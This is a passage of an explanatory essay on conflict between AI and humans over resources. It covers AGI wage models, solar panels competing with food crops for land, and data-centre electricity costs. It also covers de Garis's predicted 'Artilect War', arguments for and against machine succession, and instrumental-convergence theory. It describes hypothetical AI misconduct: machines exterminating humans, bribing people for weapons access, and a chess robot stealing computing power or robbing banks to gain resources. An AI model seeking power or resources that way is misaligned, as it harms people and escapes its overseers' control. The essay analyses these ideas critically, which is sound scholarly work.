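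Labour's share of income then falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. But he also cites estimates that human brains today perform thousands of times as many operations as all computers combined, so this limit is a long way off.

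Restrepo nonetheless argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI, because a group of workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. His result differs from the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing, the only kind of capital in his model. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already earn more because they have machines to work with. In their model, the wage after full automation equals what people would earn with no machines, so Restrepo's guarantee would allow a large fall from current wages.

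Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also identifies an exception. If the economy depends on other finite resources, people in the zone without AI must compete for them with everyone outside it. They may be unable to continue their old way of life because they can no longer afford the land. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He also shows that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that does little to help people who own no land.

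### A hectare of solar panels

Smith grants a similar exception, since comparative advantage protects human jobs only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Computing power is such a limit as long as chips are hard to make. But if companies can turn more energy into more computing, AI and humans compete for the same energy, and its price could rise until people cannot afford food. Smith compares this to the fate of horses, which remained good at pulling things but fell out of use when the land and labor they needed became more valuable elsewhere. He doubts that energy will become the only constraint, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

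In his 2026 repost of the essay, Smith puts more weight on the exception. He writes that the real economic danger is that AI will take the land and energy people need, and he calls for laws to stop data centres from using too much of either.

Round, illustrative figures for a hectare of farmland show how the competition could work. If solar panels covered the whole hectare and produced 400 kW on average, day and night, they would generate about 3.5 GWh a year, worth about $175,000 at 5 cents per kWh. Real solar farms leave gaps between the panels and may produce only a third as much. Planted with maize, the same hectare might yield 10 tonnes, worth $1,800 at $180 a tonne. That much maize could feed about 40 people for a year at 2,500 kilocalories a day, if they ate it themselves and wasted none.

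The rent that the solar firm and the farmer can each offer depends on how much they have left after costs. The solar firm's revenue is nearly a hundred times the farmer's, but its panels, with a peak output of about 2 MW, cost $2 million at $1 per watt. That is about $161,000 a year if the firm repays the money over 30 years at 7 per cent interest, which leaves about $14,000 for rent, before maintenance. If the farmer spends $1,300 on seed, fertiliser and machinery, he can pay $500. To keep the land, he must charge enough for maize to match the solar firm's offer.

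| Cost of panels per watt | Rent a solar firm could pay per hectare | Cost of one person's maize for a year |
|---|---|---|
| No solar firm bidding | $500 | $45 |
| $1.00 | $14,000 | $380 |
| $0.50 | $95,000 | $2,400 |
| Almost nothing | $175,000 | $4,400 |

Cheaper panels make food more expensive in this example, because they let the solar firm offer more for the land. At today's panel costs, the price of maize would already be disastrous for people who live on two or three dollars a day, although most people in rich countries could afford it even at the price in the last row. A diet with meat would need several times as much land.

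The bottom row also shows how an economy can produce an enormous amount while a worker cannot earn enough to eat. Suppose hardware is almost free, so that land for producing energy is the only real cost, and a machine drawing 1 kW can replace a worker. The worker can then earn no more than the value of 1 kW, about $440 a year. But the land needed to feed that worker, a fortieth of a hectare, could produce 10 kW of electricity, worth about $4,400 a year, because solar panels turn far more sunlight into electricity than crops turn into food. Doubling the price of electricity would double both amounts, so the worker still could not afford food.

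These results depend on the price of electricity staying at 5 cents while firms cover farmland with panels. More panels would normally lower the price, unless demand for computing grew just as fast. Firms would also have little reason to outbid farmers while they could build in deserts, where the sun is stronger and the land is cheaper.

### Ownership, taxes and transfers

Rising rents enrich families that own their land, and shares help in the same way. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation without a fixed resource, capital earns 50 per cent a year and loses 10 per cent to wear. A household with $50,000 invested could spend $11,000 in the first year and reinvest the rest, and its wealth and spending would both grow by 18 per cent a year. A household with no savings would have only the reduced wage. Returns this high are unlikely in practice, but there would still be a gap between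 the two households if returns were lower.

Governments can close some of this gap. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the proceeds. Korinek and Suh consider reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. If there are enough of these jobs, human labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing after machines can do everything. They also find that slower automation could benefit workers considerably, though society would give up a growing share of its output.

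When land prices are rising, a fixed payment may not keep up with the price of food. A pension of $5,000 a year covers a person's maize in every row of the table, but it would not if electricity rose to 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A share of land rents would keep pace with food prices, because bidding for land raises both. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, or nearly a fifth of a hectare per person. If every hectare earned the same rent and the total were divided equally, each person would receive enough to rent about seven times the land needed for their maize.

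The economics therefore does not imply that people must go hungry. Smith thinks most governments would step in before that happened, by taxing AI's owners or limiting the energy AI can use. But he also gives examples of governments that failed to protect people in much milder conflicts over resources. Farms take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. Historians think that growing crops for sale worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions.

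### Electricity and memory chips in 2025 and 2026

Data centres already compete with households for electricity. The companies buying the power are owned and run by people and serve human customers, so this is evidence of rivalry for resources, not of machines acting for themselves. Researchers disagree about how much this competition costs households.

CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a Cornell University study of four large US power grids, on which spending rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025. The researchers attributed $8.25 billion of the 2025 total to data centres, which paid about $3 billion. Households accounted for just under $3.5 billion but were billed more than $16 billion, mainly because grid operators often divide costs by past consumption, and data centres that have not been built yet have no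 past consumption. The team also estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by almost 20 per cent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and 17 per cent around Dallas, but found no significant change in places with few data centres, such as New York.

Kantra notes in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* (2026) that wholesale prices make up only part of a household's bill. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied what customers paid at 42 utilities serving 385 data centres. According to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, they estimate that data centres built between 2020 and 2025 added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices. This is about $1.70 a month for a home using 1,000 kWh, and about 4 per cent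 of the rise in household prices over the period. Industrial prices rose by more, with data centres adding $5.40 per megawatt-hour, or about 15 per cent of the increase. The paper is preliminary, and its figures depend on a statistical estimate of what prices would have been without the data centres.

A review by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy also concludes that data centres are not the main cause of higher household prices. T&D World's *Columbia Study* reports that the review gives more weight to ageing equipment, the cost of preparing the grid for severe weather, and fuel prices. About 70 per cent of US transformers and transmission lines are at least 25 years old. Google's philanthropic arm supported the review, so its conclusion calls for some caution, but the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimates are consistent with it.

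The strongest evidence of a large effect comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* reports that auction prices rose by roughly 1,000 per cent in two years, to a record $333.44 per megawatt-day in December 2025, before falling to $325 in July 2026. PJM's independent monitor attributed $29.4 billion of the cost of four auctions to data centres. PJM had estimated that higher auction costs would add 1.5 to 5 per cent to some household bills.

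A Bloomberg analysis found that wholesale electricity prices near data centres had risen by as much as 267 per cent in five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring up to 267%*. This is the total increase in the worst-affected places, not an estimate of how much of it data centres caused.

Economists at the Dallas Federal Reserve and the University of California, Davis, estimate that data centres built in the past five years have raised the cost of generating US electricity by 5 to 15 per cent. If companies build everything they have planned, the increase would reach 20 to 60 per cent by the end of 2028. *From data centres to higher electricity prices* (2026), the investment newsletter that reports these figures, expresses doubt that companies will build many of the planned sites.

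Data centres can also lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, by spreading its fixed costs over more customers. ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?* reports that one Indiana utility expects its agreements with data centres to eventually save households $7 to $9 a month. The effect on bills depends largely on who pays for new power stations and lines. In March 2026, seven technology companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to cover these costs, but the pledge is voluntary.

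AI companies and ordinary buyers also compete for a limited supply of memory chips. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon wafer as standard memory for the same storage, according to Micron, one of the three largest manufacturers. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers, citing demand from data centres. Supply was also tight because manufacturers had cut production when prices collapsed in 2023. Korinek and Suh expect shortages of chips and chip-making equipment to be temporary because companies can build more factories, though nobody can make more of the minerals used in chips.

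## War among humans over building the machines, and the case for machine successors

Hugo de Garis predicts that humans will fight a war over whether to build superintelligent machines. He expects it to kill billions of people, probably before any such machine exists. De Garis is an Australian who spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to build artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China.

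De Garis repeated the prediction for about twenty years with few changes. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he argued that 21st-century politics would center on whether humans or machines are to be the dominant species, and called for a world conference on the subject. A companion paper, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), named the two sides. He described the war at length in a book manuscript, *The Artilect War* (2001), and published a book with the same title in 2005. The shortest complete version is a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*.

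### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine vastly more intelligent than a human. He calls people who want to build artilects Cosmists, after the cosmos, and people who oppose building them Terrans, after the Latin for Earth. A smaller camp, the Cyborgs, wants to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

Three of the six arguments de Garis gives the Cosmists are reasons to want artilects. Human life is short and confined to one planet, whereas artilects could live forever and explore the universe. Building them could satisfy the religious feelings of people who cannot believe in a traditional religion, and some would find building a god magnificent in itself. The other three arguments are that people will build artilects anyway because humans are curious, the industry will be the world's largest, and the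 United States and China cannot let each other get ahead in robot soldiers. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis expected weapons laboratories to hire Cosmists and governments to protect them even if most voters were Terrans.

The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might see humans as pests and could easily exterminate them. De Garis thinks builders could never rule this out, because he believes the only practical way to make something as complex as a brain is to evolve it. A program makes random changes to a circuit, tests the results, keeps the best and repeats. Engineers can observe what the finished circuit does, but they cannot predict what a modified version will do, or guarantee that a rule against harming humans will survive the next round of changes. Companies build today's AI systems differently, by adjusting billions of numbers in small, calculated steps. But engineers still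 cannot predict a system's future behaviour from its design, so this argument has held up better than his hardware forecasts.

Terrans also object that Cosmists would be gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. De Garis expects many people to feel revulsion at alien minds as well, and he thinks this would matter politically whether or not it was justified.

The Cyborgs hope to prevent the war by turning everyone into an artilect. De Garis calls this naive, because people would convert at different rates and many would refuse. He calculates that artilect material the size of a grain of sugar could out-compute a human brain by a factor of trillions, so a person with such a grain in their head would be an "artilect in human disguise". Terrans would hate Cyborgs as much as they hate artilects, and would become more paranoid because they could not tell which neighbours had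 converted. Moravec's rule that people who upload must leave Earth was meant to address the same problem.

De Garis described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist, and he kept building artificial brains while warning people about them. He continued because he believed that dangerous machines were still decades away and that useful ones would come sooner.

### Why Terrans would attack first

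De Garis gives the Terrans about an even chance of winning a war against Cosmists, who are human, and no chance against advanced artilects. The Terrans therefore have to attack before the artilects exist, a form of what political scientists call preventive war. He expects them to think it reasonable to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. But the Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves, so the planned purge turns into a world war.

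The Cosmists' preparations greatly weaken the case for attacking. Suppose a purge would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people and be certain to prevent artilects. Counting only people now alive, the purge saves lives on average if the chance that artilects would otherwise exterminate everyone is above 1 in 800. Now suppose, closer to what de Garis expects, that the war kills 4 billion people and the Terrans have a 50% chance of winning. If they lose, the surviving 4 billion still face the artilects. In that case, attacking saves lives on average only if the chance of extermination is above two-thirds.

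Terrans who value the survival of the species beyond the number of lives at stake might attack over a smaller risk. But they would need to be confident that the war itself would not wipe out the species. Otherwise they would have good reason to try treaties, inspections or sabotage first.

De Garis gave different accounts of how the war would start. In the 2008 paper, Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin killing Cosmists. In the 2001 manuscript, accidents with intelligent machines lead the United Nations to attempt a ban, other countries may embargo those that refuse to comply, and eventually every country becomes Terran. A few hundred Cosmists then hide on an asteroid, perhaps disguised as a mining company or a religious order. They build artilects there, along with a weapon such as self-copying machines that eat plants, and threaten to use the weapon on Earth when the Terrans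 find them. If the Cosmists lose, a later generation tries again, until one succeeds. He presented this as a sample scenario and admitted it was speculative.

The asteroid version requires only a tiny group with a weapon that can kill billions, so it is not really a war between two halves of humanity. Such a group would be dangerous whatever its cause.

Both versions require AI to improve slowly enough for the camps to form. When a reader pointed this out, de Garis agreed that very rapid progress would leave no time for a war between humans. He thought the public would need five to ten years to react and would have decades, because even the first real achievements in building artificial brains were at least fifty years away. Language models that hold fluent conversations arrived in less than half that time. This does not show how long it will take to get from impressive machines to uncontrollable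 ones, but it weakens de Garis's reason for expecting decades.

### A war about dominance

De Garis compares the dispute he predicts, over which species should be dominant, to the one between capitalists and communists over who should own capital. The winner would control the planet's energy and matter, but in his account the camps are not fighting to obtain them.

De Garis suggested in 1990 that resources could be one reason for artilects to turn on people. Their "moral circuits" could change until they felt no sympathy for humans, and if materials were short, they might then remove humans as the "hungriest" of the inferior species. He also argued that artilects would have trouble sharing resources among themselves. If they improve by building modified offspring that are immortal and refuse to be switched off, every experiment adds another permanent consumer. Artilects could limit their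 experiments, replace older artilects with newer ones, or move into space to look for more resources.

De Garis thought the artilects would probably leave Earth. There are about a trillion trillion other stars, and he doubted that advanced artilects would want to stay on a "provincial little planet". Humans and artilects would then have little reason to fight over Earth. But the Terrans could not know in advance that the artilects would leave, so they might still attack the Cosmists. De Garis considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects, but thought some Terrans would reject even this because the artilects could come back. Plentiful energy and matter would therefore not prevent the war he predicted, since it comes from fear of what artilects might do.

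### 10^16 against 10^40

De Garis estimates that the human brain performs up to 10^16 bit operations a second, based on 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each and a signalling rate of up to 10 bits a second per connection. A hand-held artilect would store one bit on each of about 10^24 atoms and switch every atom in 10^-15 seconds, performing 10^39 bit operations a second. The 2001 manuscript gives this figure, and the 2008 paper rounds it up to 10^40, which is about right for an object the size of an apple. At 10^40, the artilect would be 10^24 times as fast as the brain.

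This compares a working brain with a theoretical maximum. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so 10^40 erasures a second would release more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. De Garis knew that heat would be a problem and relied on reversible computing, which avoids it by never erasing information. But real devices waste some energy on every operation, and usually more when they run faster. For an artilect to use no more power than an electric heater, about one kilowatt, each operation could waste only 10^-37 joules, nearly 30,000 trillion times less than the minimum for erasing a bit.

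Speed is also not the same as intelligence, as de Garis acknowledged when he wrote that the best supercomputers of 2008 were close to 10^16 but far from intelligent. The figure for the brain is uncertain too. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

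These errors barely weaken the prediction of war, because even a machine a hundred times as capable as a person would be frightening enough to provoke one. They weaken the Cosmists' case more, because the Cosmists use the enormous ratio to argue that one artilect is worth more than all of humanity.

### "Gigadeath"

De Garis graphs deaths in major wars, with 1 million for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He extends the trend to the late 21st century and gets billions of deaths, which he calls "gigadeath".

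The projected death toll depends heavily on which wars the graph includes. The table's projections assume that deaths grow at a constant percentage rate from an earlier war to the Second World War, with its toll set at 70 million, and keep growing at that rate until 2085.

| Earlier war used to set the growth rate | Deaths in a major war in 2085 |
|---|---|
| Napoleonic wars, 1 million deaths | 6.7 billion |
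| Napoleonic wars, 5 million deaths | 1.2 billion |
| First World War, 20 million deaths | 69 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 25 million deaths | 400 million |

Historians usually put deaths in the Napoleonic wars at several million, so the second row is more realistic than the first. The death toll predicted in the third row is larger than the population will be. De Garis left out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864 that killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people. Even a perfect fit would show only how many people a major war would kill if one happened, and would give no reason to expect one.

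Researchers disagree about whether war is becoming less deadly. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it is, pointing to the absence of war between great powers since 1945. Aaron Clauset tested this in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the relative peace since 1945 could be due to chance, and that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be good statistical evidence of a change. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in 2016, using data covering two thousand years. None of this work supports the steady climb on de Garis's graph.

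It does offer him a better argument. The sizes of wars vary so much that the largest so far is a poor guide to the largest possible. A war that kills billions is possible, and nuclear weapons may already be enough to cause it, but the reason to think so is not a line drawn through three data points.

### Votes at the end of a lecture

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did. He concluded that the dispute would be more bitter because the sides were so evenly matched.

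People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are probably more interested in them than most, and this audience had just heard a passionate account from a man who was building artificial brains. A broader survey showed no sign of an even split. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults in 2025 and reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute has an interest in this result, and its question differs from de Garis's.

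Even a genuine 50/50 split would not make war likely, since many countries divide evenly on bitter questions and settle them by voting. De Garis also reported that most people in his audiences were, like him, highly ambivalent, and people that undecided are unlikely to kill over the question.

### Apocalypse without God

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads de Garis as part of a religious tradition. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies so they can live there. He finds the same features in popular books on robotics. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he treats Moravec's and Kurzweil's books as the main texts and de Garis's 2005 book as one of several that support them.

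De Garis would accept much of this, since he called Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and the artilect a kind of god. He also believed the Cosmists would eventually win and that the rise of artilects might follow from the laws of physics, which resembles the belief that God has fixed the end in advance. The transformation of people fits his views less well, because he thought an artilect built out of him would overwhelm his old self, and that he might as well build one from scratch and think of it as his child.

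According to a recent essay from the Social Science Research Council, AI narratives often treat a period of upheaval as a necessary step towards paradise. De Garis, by contrast, wrote that he lay awake trying to find a realistic way to avoid the war but could not find one.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci takes the comparison as a reason for scepticism, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. That record is a good reason to distrust a forecaster's confidence, especially when the forecast also satisfies a religious longing. But a prediction that resembles the Book of Revelation can still be right, so de Garis's arguments about weapons and machines should be judged on their merits.

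Colleagues' replies to de Garis ranged from technical objections to doubts about his sanity. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, describes another computer scientist asking whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". Kurzweil debated him on the BBC and took the optimistic side. A programmer who had written AI software for years told him that machines cannot fire missiles unless people give them the ability. De Garis replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine could bribe someone for access, perhaps with a cure for cancer.

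Another correspondent argued that humans evolved past apes without feeling any need to exterminate them. De Garis answered that nobody could be certain artilects would be as tolerant. He could have replied more strongly that people have taken much of the apes' forest without any hostility toward them.

These objections are mostly about how artilects would behave. They do not address the war itself, which requires only that enough Terrans are afraid.

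### Should machines inherit the resources?

Cosmists also claim that it could be morally right for machines to replace humanity and take over the resources it uses. De Garis defends this claim with a story about an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago, when the only life is bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything more complex. Plants, people and Beethoven's Ninth will never exist. He argues that if this would be a tragedy, so would deciding never to build artilects, whose achievements would be as far beyond humans as a symphony is beyond bacteria.

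Most people would probably agree that the alien destroyed something valuable. But as far as anyone knows, bacteria feel nothing and have no plans for their lives, so their deaths are a poor guide to how bad it would be to kill billions of people. Complex life also did not wipe out bacteria. And the alien prevented complex life forever, whereas a ban on artilects could last only until people knew how to build them safely. Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point. A Cosmist who wants good artilects, not just any artilects, should therefore be willing to wait.

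A more careful version of the claim is that machines could do more good than humans with each unit of energy or matter. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), describe possible machines that would get far more well-being than humans out of the same resources. If the only aim is to maximise total well-being, such machines should get everything, but they point out that giving machines 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent would be almost as good by that standard and vastly better for humans. With resources on the scale of the solar system, even the smaller share could support people in great comfort. The argument for machine inheritance therefore gives very little support to human extinction.

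### Three kinds of cosmism

De Garis's Cosmists would risk their own grandchildren to build artilects. Russian cosmism, a much older movement, has nearly the opposite attitude to people. Nikolai Fyodorov, a 19th-century Moscow librarian, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever died, and to settle other planets so that the resurrected would have somewhere to live. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of rocket theory, knew Fyodorov and shared his hopes for space.

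Goertzel's version of Cosmism, in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), is a practical philosophy based on joy, growth and choice. He expects humans to merge with technology and spread through the universe, and minds to move into computers if they choose. In de Garis's terms, he is closer to a Cyborg than a Cosmist because he wants people to take part in the future he describes.

### Recent defenders of machine succession

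Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is probably the most eminent defender of machine succession. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for it and not to resist. He explained why in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no authority can make all of humanity act together, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He thinks people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, as Moravec did.

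Sutton's argument ends with the most general form of the resource conflict prediction, which he states as a tendency without giving a mechanism. Even if he is right that succession is inevitable, that would not make it good, just as people try to avoid being murdered even though everyone dies.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, tries to derive its values from physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by two writers using pseudonyms, claimed that the universe favours forms of life that are better at capturing and using energy, and it professed no particular loyalty to biological life. One of the writers was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs a computer hardware company. Many people who use the label want faster technological progress and less regulation, and do not want humans replaced. The argument from physics fails anyway, because a tendency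 in nature is not a reason to help it along.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, sets a higher standard. His "worthy successor" is a machine so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities. Faggella doubts that the current race between companies will produce such a machine, and he wants governments to coordinate to slow the race. De Garis's scheme has no category for someone who wants machines to succeed humanity but also wants to restrain the people building them.

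### The critics of succession

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, attack this whole family of ideas in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). Their acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, extropianism and modern cosmism. They trace these movements to 20th-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed intelligence and tried to breed better ones. They argue that the pursuit of a machine utopia harms people now and concentrates power. They want companies to build limited systems that serve specific purposes and that engineers can test properly.

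The seven movements disagree about many things, including whether to build superintelligence at all, and an idea's origins do not show that it is false. Still, de Garis's views provide some evidence for the charge. He suspected that Cosmists would have higher IQs than Terrans, and he thought the state might one day require parents to remove "inferior" genes from their children.

Other critics would accept a worthy successor in principle but doubt that anyone is about to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values have many parts, and that losing even one could ruin the future. A machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. If he is right, a superintelligence that killed humanity and took all the resources might do nothing with them that even a Cosmist would consider worthwhile.

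In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without people. He thought humans who sided with the aliens would be making a mistake, and that "Which side are you on?" would be a reasonable question to ask them. Cosmists can reply that people once defended loyalty to their own race in much the same way. But preferring one's own kind in a fight for survival is easier to justify than preferring it when handing out jobs or votes, and refusing to be exterminated does not require believing that humans are superior.

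### De Garis's political steps and the events of 2025 and 2026

De Garis predicted that the debate would spread from specialists to the public, that Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties would form, and that opponents would then assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn robot factories.

The debate has spread. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The proposed ban is a Terran demand in de Garis's sense, although it allows for building the machines later.

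No major party has formed around the question of whether to build superintelligent machines, but political donors have begun to divide over AI. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, announced a campaign fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, then organised a rival network in favour of regulation, and the AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The two networks disagree mainly about safety rules and whether states may write their own, not about whether machines should become the dominant species.

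De Garis suspected that a fair number of other AI builders would come to share his worry about what they were making and feel obliged to warn the public. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies continued to develop the technology. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk says the quarrel was one reason he helped to found OpenAI, a competitor to Google's laboratory, which de Garis's Terrans would have tried to shut down.

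There has been some violence. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an apparent threat from a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a 20-year-old man of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the man was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI. The attack closely resembles those de Garis predicted, and the motive appears to be the one he gave. But it was one man's attack, and groups campaigning for a pause in AI development condemned it, whereas de Garis's war requires large numbers of organised people to approve of such acts.

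Much of the local opposition to AI has been about land, water and electricity. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American data centre projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed by March 2025. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers".

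## Why a machine might want more resources whatever its goal

Moravec and de Garis expected at least some machines to keep wanting more energy and matter, which is premise 2 of the argument. Some defenders of this premise argue that resources help with almost any goal, so a machine that plans well will try to get them. Others argue that machines that gather resources will spread at the expense of machines that do not, whatever their designers intended.

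### A robot that plays chess

The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. His example was a robot built only to play good chess. More computing power would let it examine more positions, and money would buy it books and coaching, so it has a reason to get both. If nothing in its goals counts against theft, it might break into computers or rob a bank. It also has a reason to hurry, because it can use resources for longer if it gets them sooner, and rivals cannot take what it already has.

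Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom named the claim instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five means that suit many ends: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argued that these means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Critics mostly accept that at least some of the means are this widely useful, but dispute the inference that many agents will probably pursue them.

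A few goals are clear exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and two AIs that share a goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control.

### More options never make the best one worse

The simplest formal version of the claim takes one line. Let A be the set of plans an agent can carry out now, and B the set it could carry out with more resources. If B contains every plan in A, then for any way u of valuing plans,

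max u over B ≥ max u over A

Whatever its goal, an agent with two power stations can do anything it could do with one, because it can leave the second idle.

But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so an agent that wants to write one good poem may gain nothing from a second power station. The result also assumes that the agent gets its extra options without losing any of its existing ones. If building the power station takes years, or frightens the neighbours into attacking, then B no longer contains all the plans in A.

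Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a stronger result for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent scores every outcome and picks the plan with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Nobody knows the agent's scores, so Tarsney treats them as random. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to get a high score, that any pattern of scores is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He defines power as the range of probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If that position also extends the agent's influence in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

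For example, suppose that three possible outcomes each have a one-third chance of happening. With more power, an agent could raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at a quarter each. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would gain from this. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that agents will make sacrifices and take risks to get power.

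How much risk an agent will take to gain power depends on its preferences. Suppose a failed attempt to gain the extra power in this example would certainly bring the worst outcome. An agent that likes only one of the three outcomes will accept up to a 1 in 3 chance of failure, while an agent that likes two equally and dislikes the third will accept at most 1 in 9. Tarsney calls the first type of agent "hard to please" and the second "easy to please".

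The same difference limits what anyone can predict. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes can either rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will rule it out, because that guarantees an outcome it likes, while raising the probability of a favourite gives it only a five in six chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise that outcome's probability, because that gives it a chance of one half instead of one third. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

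He finds the results more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents, unless they already expect to do very well without it or the attempt would require giving up a great deal. In a world where many strong parties check each other, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet life, so the theorems predict much less.

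In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can sometimes gain power without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing the others' power. But when power comes from energy or land, one agent's gain leaves less for others.

### The valley and the laboratory

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It responds partly to claims that powerful machines would leave people alone, such as the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are too abundant to fight over.

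In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. The agent divides its resources among them, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. At the end, the agent gives each region a score and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

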